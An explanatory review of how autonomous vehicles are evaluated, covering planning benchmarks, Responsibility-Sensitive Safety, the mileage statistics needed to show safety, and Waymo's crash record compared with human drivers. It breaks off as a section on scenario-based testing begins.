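In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded situation and proposes a path, which the tester compares with what the human driver did. The proposed path does not affect the rest of the recording, so the planner's errors never accumulate. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the vehicle according to the plan, and the planner's next input reflects where the vehicle went. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a large planning benchmark based on real traffic, distinguishes two closed-loop versions. In the non-reactive version, other road users follow their recorded paths and may hit the simulated vehicle if it drives more slowly than the recorded one did. In the reactive version, a planning model controls the tracked road users so they can respond to the vehicle.

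*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of test on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned by imitation | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Learned by imitation | 82 | 50 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | A rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
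| PDM-Closed | Rules, with 15 candidate paths simulated and scored | 42 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of all the planners tested, even though its only inputs are the centre line of the route and the vehicle's own recent motion, with no information about other road users. In one scenario it correctly predicted which lane the human would choose, but then extrapolated its own small errors until it left the road. IDM drove safely but got a poor open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human.

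These results discredited distance from a human's path as a measure of driving, but they are weaker evidence that rule-based planners are better than learned ones. Every planner received the true positions of all objects, and PDM-Closed scored its candidates with a formula close to the benchmark's own. The simulated traffic also ran on a version of IDM, which *Towards learning-based planning* says may give an IDM planner an unfair advantage. Learned planners have since improved. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), a learned planner with a refinement step scores highest of those compared on a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios, just ahead of a textbook planner that scores 79.3.

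Better open-loop measures have also appeared, such as the NAVSIM benchmark, which scores a four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort instead of measuring its distance from the human's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight methods and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and closed-loop driving scores. It found no significant correlation between distance from the human's path and closed-loop scores across seven methods. Eight methods is a small sample, and some ranked differently on NAVSIM than in closed loop. SafeDrive had the best collision score and came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. The rankings therefore differ partly because the benchmarks reward caution differently.

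### What current benchmarks measure

The main benchmarks differ in what the planner receives and in what happens after its first plan.

| Benchmark | Input to the planner | After the first plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | Simulated sensor data | Closed-loop driving on short routes |
| Fail2Drive | Mostly simulated sensor data | Closed-loop driving on familiar and altered versions of each route |
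| NAVSIM v2, difficult split (navhard) | Real images, then synthetic ones | New plans from nearby positions, without continuous driving |
| interPlan | True positions of objects | Closed-loop driving with added hazards |
| WOD-E2E | Real images | The test ends |

Bench2Drive has 220 routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a car that finishes its route but does both scores 42. TFv6 is the best model in the comparison in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), with a driving score of 94.70 and 82.1 per cent of routes completed successfully. *CLEAR* (2026) also claims the top place in its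 own comparison. *LEAD* (2025), which introduced TFv6, reports that the model's driving score is within two points of that of the expert program it learned from, but its success rate is still ten points behind.

High scores on Bench2Drive can hide a model's drift. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's default controller sometimes replaces a model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. Switching this off on a ten-route subset cut the driving score of UniAD, a widely cited end-to-end model, from 53.42 to 19.76, but barely changed that of another model, VAD. A program that ignored its sensors and drove towards the route points at a constant five metres a second scored 48.57. Ten routes are too few for a precise ranking, but the controller had evidently been correcting much of UniAD's drift, which a closed-loop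 test should expose.

The routes are also only about 150 metres long, with one hazard each (*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, 2026). Scores are much lower on the Longest6 v2 benchmark, which has much longer routes. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a driving score of 7 for HiP-AD, which scores 86.77 on Bench2Drive, and 22 for SimLingo, which scores 85.07. Part of the drop comes from the scoring method. Penalties multiply, so a car that hits one vehicle per kilometre scores 60 after one kilometre and 36 after two, even if its driving gets no worse. *LEAD* notes that the scoring can even reward a car for stopping early. In *CLEAR*, the earlier imitation-trained methods failed every Longest6 v2 route, and further closed-loop training, by trial and error in the simulator, improved the results substantially.

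### Altered routes and unfamiliar obstacles

Bench2Drive's scenario types also appear in its training data, so a model can do well by memorising them. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests for this with 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains an unfamiliar element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8 per cent on the routes with the unfamiliar element. SimLingo's fell from 79.3 to 55.0 per cent.

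The drop depended heavily on the kind of change. Models mostly ignored irrelevant objects beside the road, as they should, and usually still braked for unfamiliar objects when braking was needed. They did worst when the situation required an unfamiliar manoeuvre, such as waiting behind pedestrians walking in the lane or stopping at a completely blocked road. When a wall stood across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it, the scores of the four strongest models fell from around 100 to zero. One of the four, TransFuser++, has lidar, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it.

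Better perception would not have fixed all of these failures. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator. It steered around a construction site perfectly when cones and a warning sign were present, but failed every time when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left the large sign. It had apparently learned to change lanes when it detected cones, but not to avoid driving through obstacles. A rule-based program kept a success rate of 95.3 per cent on the altered routes, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. Its success shows that the routes are solvable, but is little evidence of how a rule-based planner handles situations its rules don't anticipate.

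InterPlan adds jaywalkers, crash sites and construction zones to nuPlan's recorded traffic. *G2DP* (2026) describes it as a set of 335 handcrafted scenarios and uses it to test planners trained only on ordinary nuPlan data. In *RAD-LAD* (2026), a planner that combines rules with a language model scores 74 on InterPlan. Its rule-based part alone nearly doubles the best earlier rule-based result, partly because it can change lanes and relax some rules when stuck. PDM-Closed, by contrast, considers only paths within a metre of its centre line, which are too close to it to get around a crashed car. Newer variants add more unusual behaviour. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes over 230 scenarios in which other road users follow written instructions, including some where the vehicle must obey a police officer. A separate testing method uses simulated traffic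 to search for a planner's weaknesses.

### Recovery tests on real recordings

NAVSIM v2 tests recovery without running a full simulation. The planner first produces a four-second plan from a recorded scene. It then produces new plans from synthetic images that show the scene from other positions it might have reached. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the weight of each follow-up scene as proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σ²),

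where d is its distance from the end of the first plan and σ² is 0.1 square metres. A follow-up scene half a metre away therefore gets about 29 per cent of the weight of one at the exact endpoint, and one a metre away gets less than 1 per cent. The test concentrates on positions that this particular planner is likely to reach.

Scores fall sharply between the two stages. A model in *VITAL* (2026) scores 82.3 on the recorded scenes and 47.1 on the follow-up scenes. Further training raised its score on the recorded scenes by a point and lowered its score on the follow-up scenes by about as much. Flaws in the synthetic images may cause some of the fall, so poor recovery may not explain all of it.

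The highest combined score in Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' NAVSIM comparison is 38.0, although they note that models with larger image networks score higher. Their method learns to score each candidate speed by how close it would bring the car to other road users, instead of imitating the expert's speed. In the follow-up scenes, this change raised the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 79.9 to 90.3 but lowered the progress score from 89.6 to 78.8.

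Waymo's dataset of rare situations, *WOD-E2E* (2025), contains 4,021 recorded segments of events that each make up less than 0.03 per cent of daily driving. Raters give each of several possible paths a score from 0 to 10, and a model receives roughly the score of the rated path closest to its own. According to *NTR* (2026), a path far from all of them still gets 4, which compresses the scale. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists 7.84 and 7.856 among the ten best published results on the hidden test set, a difference too small to show which model is safer. The test is also open-loop, so it measures judgement in a rare situation but not recovery from a poor first decision. *nuReasoning* (2026), a newer benchmark of rare situations, is also open-loop, and its quality score gives the most weight to resemblance to the recorded drive.

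Some recent benchmarks run closed-loop tests with realistic images. *Lao Siji* (2026) uses three of them, AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey, which reconstruct recorded streets in three dimensions and render what the cameras would see from wherever the vehicle goes. Whether results from these simulators hold on the road is a separate question.

### Planning with imperfect perception

Neither nuPlan nor interPlan tests tolerance of perception errors, because both supply the true positions of objects. A tester can measure that tolerance by connecting different planners to the same imperfect perception software. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* does this with sixteen textbook planners and the perception part of UniAD. On recorded drives, one textbook planner's plans led to a collision in 0.14 per cent of cases, against 0.53 per cent for UniAD's own planner. No textbook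 planner was best on every benchmark. The collision result is open-loop and warrants caution, but it suggests that UniAD's perception contains useful information that its planner does not use. *Comfortably Stuck* reaches a similar conclusion from closed-loop tests.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Formal rules are an alternative to learning from examples. Engineers define which situations are dangerous, specify a response, and prove that the response prevents a crash under stated assumptions. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

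Its basic rule concerns one car following another. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car, and ρ the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates by at most a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max. The minimum safe distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The formula adds the distance the rear car covers before braking to its braking distance, then subtracts the braking distance of the front car.

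Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. Then

d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

If the gap falls below this, RSS classifies the situation as dangerous and requires the rear car to brake by at least 4 metres per second squared once the response time has passed. A car that was at a safe distance and responds this way won't hit the car in front, however suddenly that car brakes within its limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies this part of RSS with formal methods. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that RSS guarantees only that a car won't cause a crash, so another driver can still hit it from behind.

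The RSS rule's guarantee applies at any speed and distance, whereas a planner trained by imitation has no comparable guarantee in states missing from its data. But the RSS guarantee holds only if the assumed values are correct. If a wet road limits the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of 58.8 metres. If the front car runs into a stationary lorry, it stops faster than any brakes could stop it, and the proof no longer applies. Developers also have a reason to choose optimistic values, because other drivers tend to cut into a 40-metre gap. Assuming that the front car never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared reduces the required gap to 32 metres, but then the guarantee doesn't cover harder braking.

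RSS also depends on correct and timely perception. If detecting the front car's braking takes another 0.3 seconds, the response time becomes 0.8 seconds and the safe distance rises to 50 metres. If perception overestimates the front car's speed by 2 metres a second, the formula gives 35.1 metres, which is about 5 metres too short. If perception misses the car altogether, the rule never applies. Keeping a safe distance also does not help a vehicle recognise that a row of cones closes a lane. RSS is therefore better suited to checking another planner's plans than to replacing that planner.

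### Do large models handle rare situations better?

Vision-language-action models for driving are built on networks pretrained on large collections of images and text. Many describe the scene and state a decision in text before they output a path. Developers hope that the general knowledge from pretraining will help in situations that are rare in driving data, such as an overturned lorry or a hand-written detour sign.

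The best evidence for this comes from *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven driving models on rare scenes from a set of 1,000 that includes accidents, road closures and bad weather. Alpamayo 2, which reasons in words, had the highest average score, at 5.06, compared with 3.52 for the best model without reasoning and 3.29 for UniAD. AutoVLA also reasons in words but scored 3.13. Scores were low overall, and averages of 3 to 5 correspond to paths that ignore an instruction or have the wrong speed. The models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

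Wagner and colleagues then checked whether the models' planned paths matched their written reasoning. Alpamayo 2's path included all its stated actions in only 14 per cent of scenes, and the most consistent model they tested did so in about half. When the two disagreed, the written reasoning usually described the better action. Removing the written reasoning improved some models' plans and worsened others', so following their own reasoning does not by itself explain why the better models generalise.

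Closed-loop results are less favourable to language models. TFv6, which tops Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' Bench2Drive comparison, uses cameras and lidar but no language model. In *Fail2Drive*, the combined score of SimLingo, which uses a language model, fell by 23.1 per cent on the altered routes, compared with 16.5 per cent for TransFuser++, which doesn't use one. SimLingo collided in 87 per cent of the runs in which pedestrians walked in its lane, and it often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. The score of Orion, another language-based model, fell by only 7.7 per cent, but it had been much lower than the other two models' scores on the familiar routes.

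Ling and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled experiment, testing the same SimLingo model on Bench2Drive with and without generated language. Language improved the driving on 14.5 per cent of routes, made it worse on 23.6 per cent, and had no clear effect on the rest. Adding a small network that decided when to generate language raised the success rate from 67.27 to 76.18 per cent. Because the model had seen these scenario types in training, the experiment doesn't show whether language helps in unfamiliar situations. It also doesn't measure what the model gained from its earlier training on images and text, since both versions had that training.

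## Road miles as evidence: how many are needed and what crash records show

Perception and planning benchmarks consist of situations that somebody recorded, altered or invented. A car in service also meets situations that nobody thought to test, and it meets each kind as often as it really occurs. This is the best argument for judging an ADS by its record on the road. Calculating the failure rate under the operational profile from separate tests would require a list of every kind of situation, how often each arises, and how often the system fails in it. Counting failures over enough miles gives an estimate of the rate without this information. For example, the count includes crashes into mattresses that fall off other cars, even if no engineer ever tested for them. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, therefore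 treat driving as random testing, in which the test cases are the situations that arise in traffic.

Road driving also tests the whole vehicle at once, including crashes that can result from a worn tyre, an outdated map or a software error. It measures crashes and injuries directly, without relying on a benchmark score to predict them. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways of reducing the road driving needed to measure residual risk. They found that every approach had substantial gaps and none could fully replace road driving.

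The main difficulty is that serious crashes are rare, so it takes a very long distance to measure their rate.

### How many miles without a failure

Suppose a fleet fails at a constant rate of r per mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of getting through n miles without a failure is (1 − r)^n, which for small r is almost exactly exp(−rn). A fleet with a clean record can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below r if a fleet failing at rate r would have had only a 5 per cent chance of such a record:

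exp(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below one per million miles, a fleet therefore needs to drive about 3 million miles without a failure. The 95 per cent means that a fleet with a higher failure rate would have at least a 95 per cent chance of a failure within that distance. It is not the probability that the fleet is safe, which also depends on what was known about the cars beforehand.

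Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to deaths on US roads in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so r is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is 275 million miles. They also asked two harder questions, which allow for real fleets having crashes.

| Question | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| With no failures so far, is the rate below the human one? | 275 million | 3.9 million |
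| What is the rate, to within 20 per cent? | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| If the rate is really 20 per cent below the human one, will the data show it? | 11 billion | 161 million |

The second figure follows from the size of random variation. A count of x failures has a relative margin of error of about 1.96/√x at 95 per cent confidence, so a margin of 20 per cent requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, failures. At the human death rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. For the third figure, let r₀ be the human rate and r₁ a rate 20 per cent lower. The required distance is

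n = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁))²,

which gives 11.3 billion miles. The constant 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent, and 0.842 gives the fleet an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating its advantage. Without the second constant, the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but a fleet that really was 20 per cent safer would fail the test half the time.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the first distance, 400 years to cover the second and more than 500 years to cover the third. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before release. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

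The figure of 11 billion miles assumes that the fleet is only 20 per cent safer than people, though it is often quoted without that assumption. A larger advantage takes far fewer miles to demonstrate. By an exact Poisson calculation, a fleet with a death rate 80 per cent below the human rate would have an almost 87 per cent chance of having no more than two deaths in about 580 million miles, which is few enough to demonstrate an advantage. The human rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet that matches an old benchmark may not match the current one.

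ISO 21448 uses the same reasoning in an example, described by Betschinske and colleagues, about an automatic emergency brake that activates without cause. The example uses the average distance people drive between rear-end collisions to calculate how far test cars must travel to show that false activations are rarer than those collisions. Rear-end collisions are common enough to make this testing feasible, although expensive. The same calculation for an ADS gives distances that no developer could cover before release.

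### Using what is known before the test

These calculations ignore everything engineers knew about the car before it drove. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge, but normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone could justify one in full, and when the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior.

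Conservative Bayesian Inference (CBI) requires only a partial description of the prior distribution. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) present in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, an assessor states a probability θ that the death rate per mile is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The assessor also states the lowest physically possible rate, which is above zero because a tyre can burst on even a perfectly driven car. Many prior distributions fit these statements, and CBI uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being tested.

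For a record without deaths, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate at the limit p that the assessor wants to rule out. After n miles, the confidence that the rate is below p is

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Suppose p is the human rate, the goal is to be 100 times safer, and the assessor is 90 per cent sure before any road testing that the car meets the goal. Setting the expression to 0.95 gives

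n = ln(19 × 0.1/0.9) / (p − ε) = 69 million miles,

a quarter of the classical 275 million. If the assessor is only 10 per cent sure, the answer is 476 million. The two methods require the same distance when θ is about 50 per cent, so CBI saves miles only for an assessor who already thinks the car more likely than not to be 100 times safer than a person.

That is a strong belief to hold before any road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. But such a subsystem still has to detect when to act. If it relies on the same perception software as the rest of the car, verifying its logic does not justify 90 per cent confidence in the car as a whole.

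A single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million under the classical method. This figure uses the paper's lowest possible rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. The increase is so large because the assessor's statement about ε also allows for an almost perfect car, for which a death would be nearly impossible. The method treats this possibility as the worst case, so one death counts very heavily against the belief that the car meets the goal. Raising the lowest possible rate to 10⁻¹² would reduce the requirement to about 920 million miles, so the result depends heavily on a number that hardly anyone can estimate well.

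CBI also applies when a fleet moves to a new city or receives new software. Suppose the fleet has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. An assessor who is 99 per cent sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car needs another 19 million death-free miles there, while one who is 80 per cent sure needs 170 million. The 170 million exceeds the 69 million required in the first city because the assessor had 90 per cent confidence in the goal there and has only a weaker, indirect belief about the second city.

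### Why disengagements failed as a measure

Before driverless fleets existed, people often compared developers by their disengagements, the times when control of a test car passes to the human driver. Disengagements are much more frequent than crashes, so trends appear quickly. But the number of disengagements depends on the driver and the route as well as the software. A company can reduce the number by choosing easier roads or telling drivers to intervene later, neither of which makes the car safer.

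Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, consider the disengagement count a misleading and potentially dangerous indicator of safety, because it gives companies a reason to lower the count instead of improving the car. As the software gets better, drivers may also trust it more and watch less closely, which makes them less able to intervene when needed. The paper still uses 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data to forecast future disengagements, but for planning tests. The measure is meaningless for a driverless taxi, because nobody is in the driver's seat to take over.

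### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes over this distance with those average human drivers would have had. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

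| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
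| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |

The counts are rounded, and the first three rows are derived from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals cover chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not errors in the human benchmark, which are the larger concern for the more common outcomes.

Waymo takes data on its own crashes from the reports NHTSA requires of ADS operators, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records. The human benchmark covers only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and excludes motorways. Waymo then makes two adjustments.

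The first correction is for human drivers' crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the police-reported rate of injury crashes accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks have no such correction. Some of those crashes probably go unreported too, which likely makes Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

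The second adjustment is for location, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. In an invented example, human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. They do a fifth of their driving downtown, so their average is 2.8. If an autonomous taxi fleet does three-fifths of its driving downtown, it should be compared with 4.4, the rate human drivers would have if they did the same share of their driving there. If the fleet has 1.4 crashes per million miles, its crash rate is 68 per cent lower than the adjusted human rate, but only 50 per cent lower than the unadjusted one.

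The human benchmark can affect a reported crash reduction more than the cars' own crash rate does. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65 per cent fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 2.49. The difference in benchmarks accounts for most of the gap between the two reductions.

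The reductions also vary with the kind of crash. At junctions, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes where Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88, a reduction of 48 per cent. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, although braking unexpectedly may make such a crash more likely.

Waymo's researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 7.1 million and later 56.7 million miles. The company's current figures apply the same method to new data, and those results have not been peer reviewed.

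### An independent count and insurance claims

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off. They then read the remaining 736 reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of the 22 per cent that qualified, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, which had driven about 50 million miles.

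Waymo's cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same four cities, according to Smart Cities Dive. That is a reduction of 68 per cent, with an interval of roughly 60 to 76 per cent to allow for chance variation in Waymo's crash count. Injury crashes were 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often. This is some evidence against the idea that the cars cause rear-end crashes by braking erratically.

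The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, where Waymo claims its largest reduction in injury crashes. IIHS measured police-reportable crashes over an earlier period, so its figures and Waymo's are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest caution about any result for a single city. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, over a distance that Collision Repair Mag gives as about 555,000 miles. At the four-city rate, human drivers would have had only about two crashes over that distance, so the Austin figure is very weak evidence either way.

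Insurance claims provide another check, since they do not depend on whether anyone called the police. Waymo summarises two studies it conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The first, peer-reviewed and published in 2024, covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 per cent fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims. By the rule of three, zero claims over that distance is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.8 injury claims per million miles. The second study covered 25 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer property claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. It also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were almost as large, at 86 and 90 per cent, so the better safety equipment in newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

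### What the present mileage establishes about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even if its crashes had involved no deaths, the classical method would give only 94.8 per cent confidence that Waymo's rate is below 1.09, just short of the usual 95. The confidence would fall to 79 per cent with one death and 57 per cent with two.

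Waymo's figures include about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so no more than about three can have been fatal, unless missing police reports add to the total. Even if all three were fatal, the rate of fatal crashes would be below 2.9 per 100 million miles with 95 per cent confidence. The mileage is therefore enough to rule out a rate three times the US death rate of 2013, but not to show that Waymo's rate is below the US rate.

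Comparing a fleet's death rate with the national rate of 1.09 is also stricter than it looks. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate divides that death by the miles of both cars. The fleet's rate divides it by the fleet's miles alone, so a fleet that drove exactly like the average person would come out above 1.09. The national rate also includes motorways and rural roads, where the risk of death per mile differs from that on city streets. A proper test would use how often drivers are involved in fatal crashes, per mile, on the streets where the fleet drives.

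Quartz (2026) reported that the fleet had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March, which implies that it drove about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace it would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027, enough to demonstrate a large reduction in deaths if there is one. It would take more than 40 years to reach the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent if that rate is as high as the human one.

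The reduction in injuries is not enough to show that deaths have also fallen. Deaths may have different causes, such as high speed, from minor injuries, and a rare software error could add a few deaths without noticeably changing the injury count.

### Disputes over the comparison

Critics object that the average human driver is a poor standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts the IIHS result but calls being safer than humans "an unlivable standard". The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for measuring its effect on road safety, because its cars replace driving as it is now. It adds that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate.

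Kalra and Paddock state that alcohol played a part in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. If a stricter benchmark excluded those crashes, and drunk drivers accounted for very few of the miles, the human death rate would be roughly 0.64 per 100 million miles. A fleet would then need about 466 million death-free miles to show that it was better. Waymo's advantage on injuries is large enough that it would remain even if the benchmark rate were halved. The objection therefore matters more for claims about deaths and for deciding what level of safety the public should demand.

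Another objection is that the cars drive in easier conditions than people do. Quartz notes that they drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out motorways. The human benchmark also leaves out motorways, and it is weighted by location because some districts are more dangerous than others. Within these limits the comparison is reasonably fair, but it provides little evidence about driving in snow, on motorways or in an unfamiliar city.

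Human and driverless driving also differ within the areas covered. Crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo cannot adjust for this because the figures on human mileage are annual averages. If a fleet suspends its service in a storm while people keep driving, only the human crash rate will include driving in the storm. A driverless car is also sometimes empty, so fewer people can be hurt. This effect is probably small, because airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo car, fell by as much as injuries did.

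Company authorship is a fair concern because Waymo has an interest in the result. The first Swiss Re study shares three of its six authors with Waymo's own crash papers. However, Waymo publishes the identification number of each crash report it uses, so anyone can check which crashes it included, and IIHS reached a similar overall result with its own selection of crashes. IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which could be wrong, but Waymo would have to have overstated it more than fivefold to account for an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes.

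### Tesla, Zoox and Apollo Go

No comparison of this quality covers the other robotaxi fleets in the IIHS data. Companies in the United States must report their crashes but not their miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo provided driverless mileage. The IIHS data include ten police-reportable crashes for Zoox and fifty for Cruise, which has since closed. Without mileage, nobody can tell whether these counts are high or low for the distance driven. Zoox did not begin public rides until 2025, after the period IIHS studied.

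Tesla's robotaxi service started in Austin in 2025 with a Tesla employee in each car. In late July 2026, Electrek estimated that its cars had driven about 380,000 miles unsupervised. At Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, people would average about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and would have none almost a quarter of the time. Even a record with no injury crashes would therefore not show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Tesla has far more miles with its supervised system, but that record reflects both the software and an attentive person.

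Baidu runs its Apollo Go robotaxis mainly in China, so neither Waymo's benchmark nor the IIHS study applies to them. Total miles or rides are not enough for a comparable analysis, which would need the driverless miles in each city, crashes sorted by severity, and the crash rate for human drivers on the same streets, based on the same definition of a crash.

IIHS wants NHTSA to require all operators to disclose their mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Researchers also want crash reports to follow the standards of other federal databases, including established injury scales. Waymo supports better reporting, which would save analysts from reading every report and guessing whether a human driver would have called the police. That method becomes impractical as fleets grow.

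## Scenario-based testing of a defined operating domain

Developers learn little from most miles of driving because they are uneventful, and they cannot choose when something difficult will happen. Suppose another driver cuts in closely once every 200 km. A team that wants to see its car handle 500 close cut-ins must then drive 100,000 km, and many of the cut-ins will be much alike. On a test track or in a simulator, the team can stage 500 in far less time and decide how close each one is. Supporters of scenario-based testing therefore propose listing the situations that the ODD contains, deciding what counts as an acceptable response to each, and testing the car in each situation.

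*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) and *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) present scenarios as a way around the "approval trap", the problem that a statistical proof requires an impractical mileage. A list of scenarios can also include rare situations as easily as common ones, so a good list is better suited than a crash rate to showing adequate performance throughout the ODD.

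PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, developed scenario-based testing for automated driving on motorways. Its successors, VVM and SET Level, extended the approach to cities and worked on simulation methods. Motorways were easier to start with because they normally have no pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic, so there are far fewer scenarios to test.

### From a description to a test

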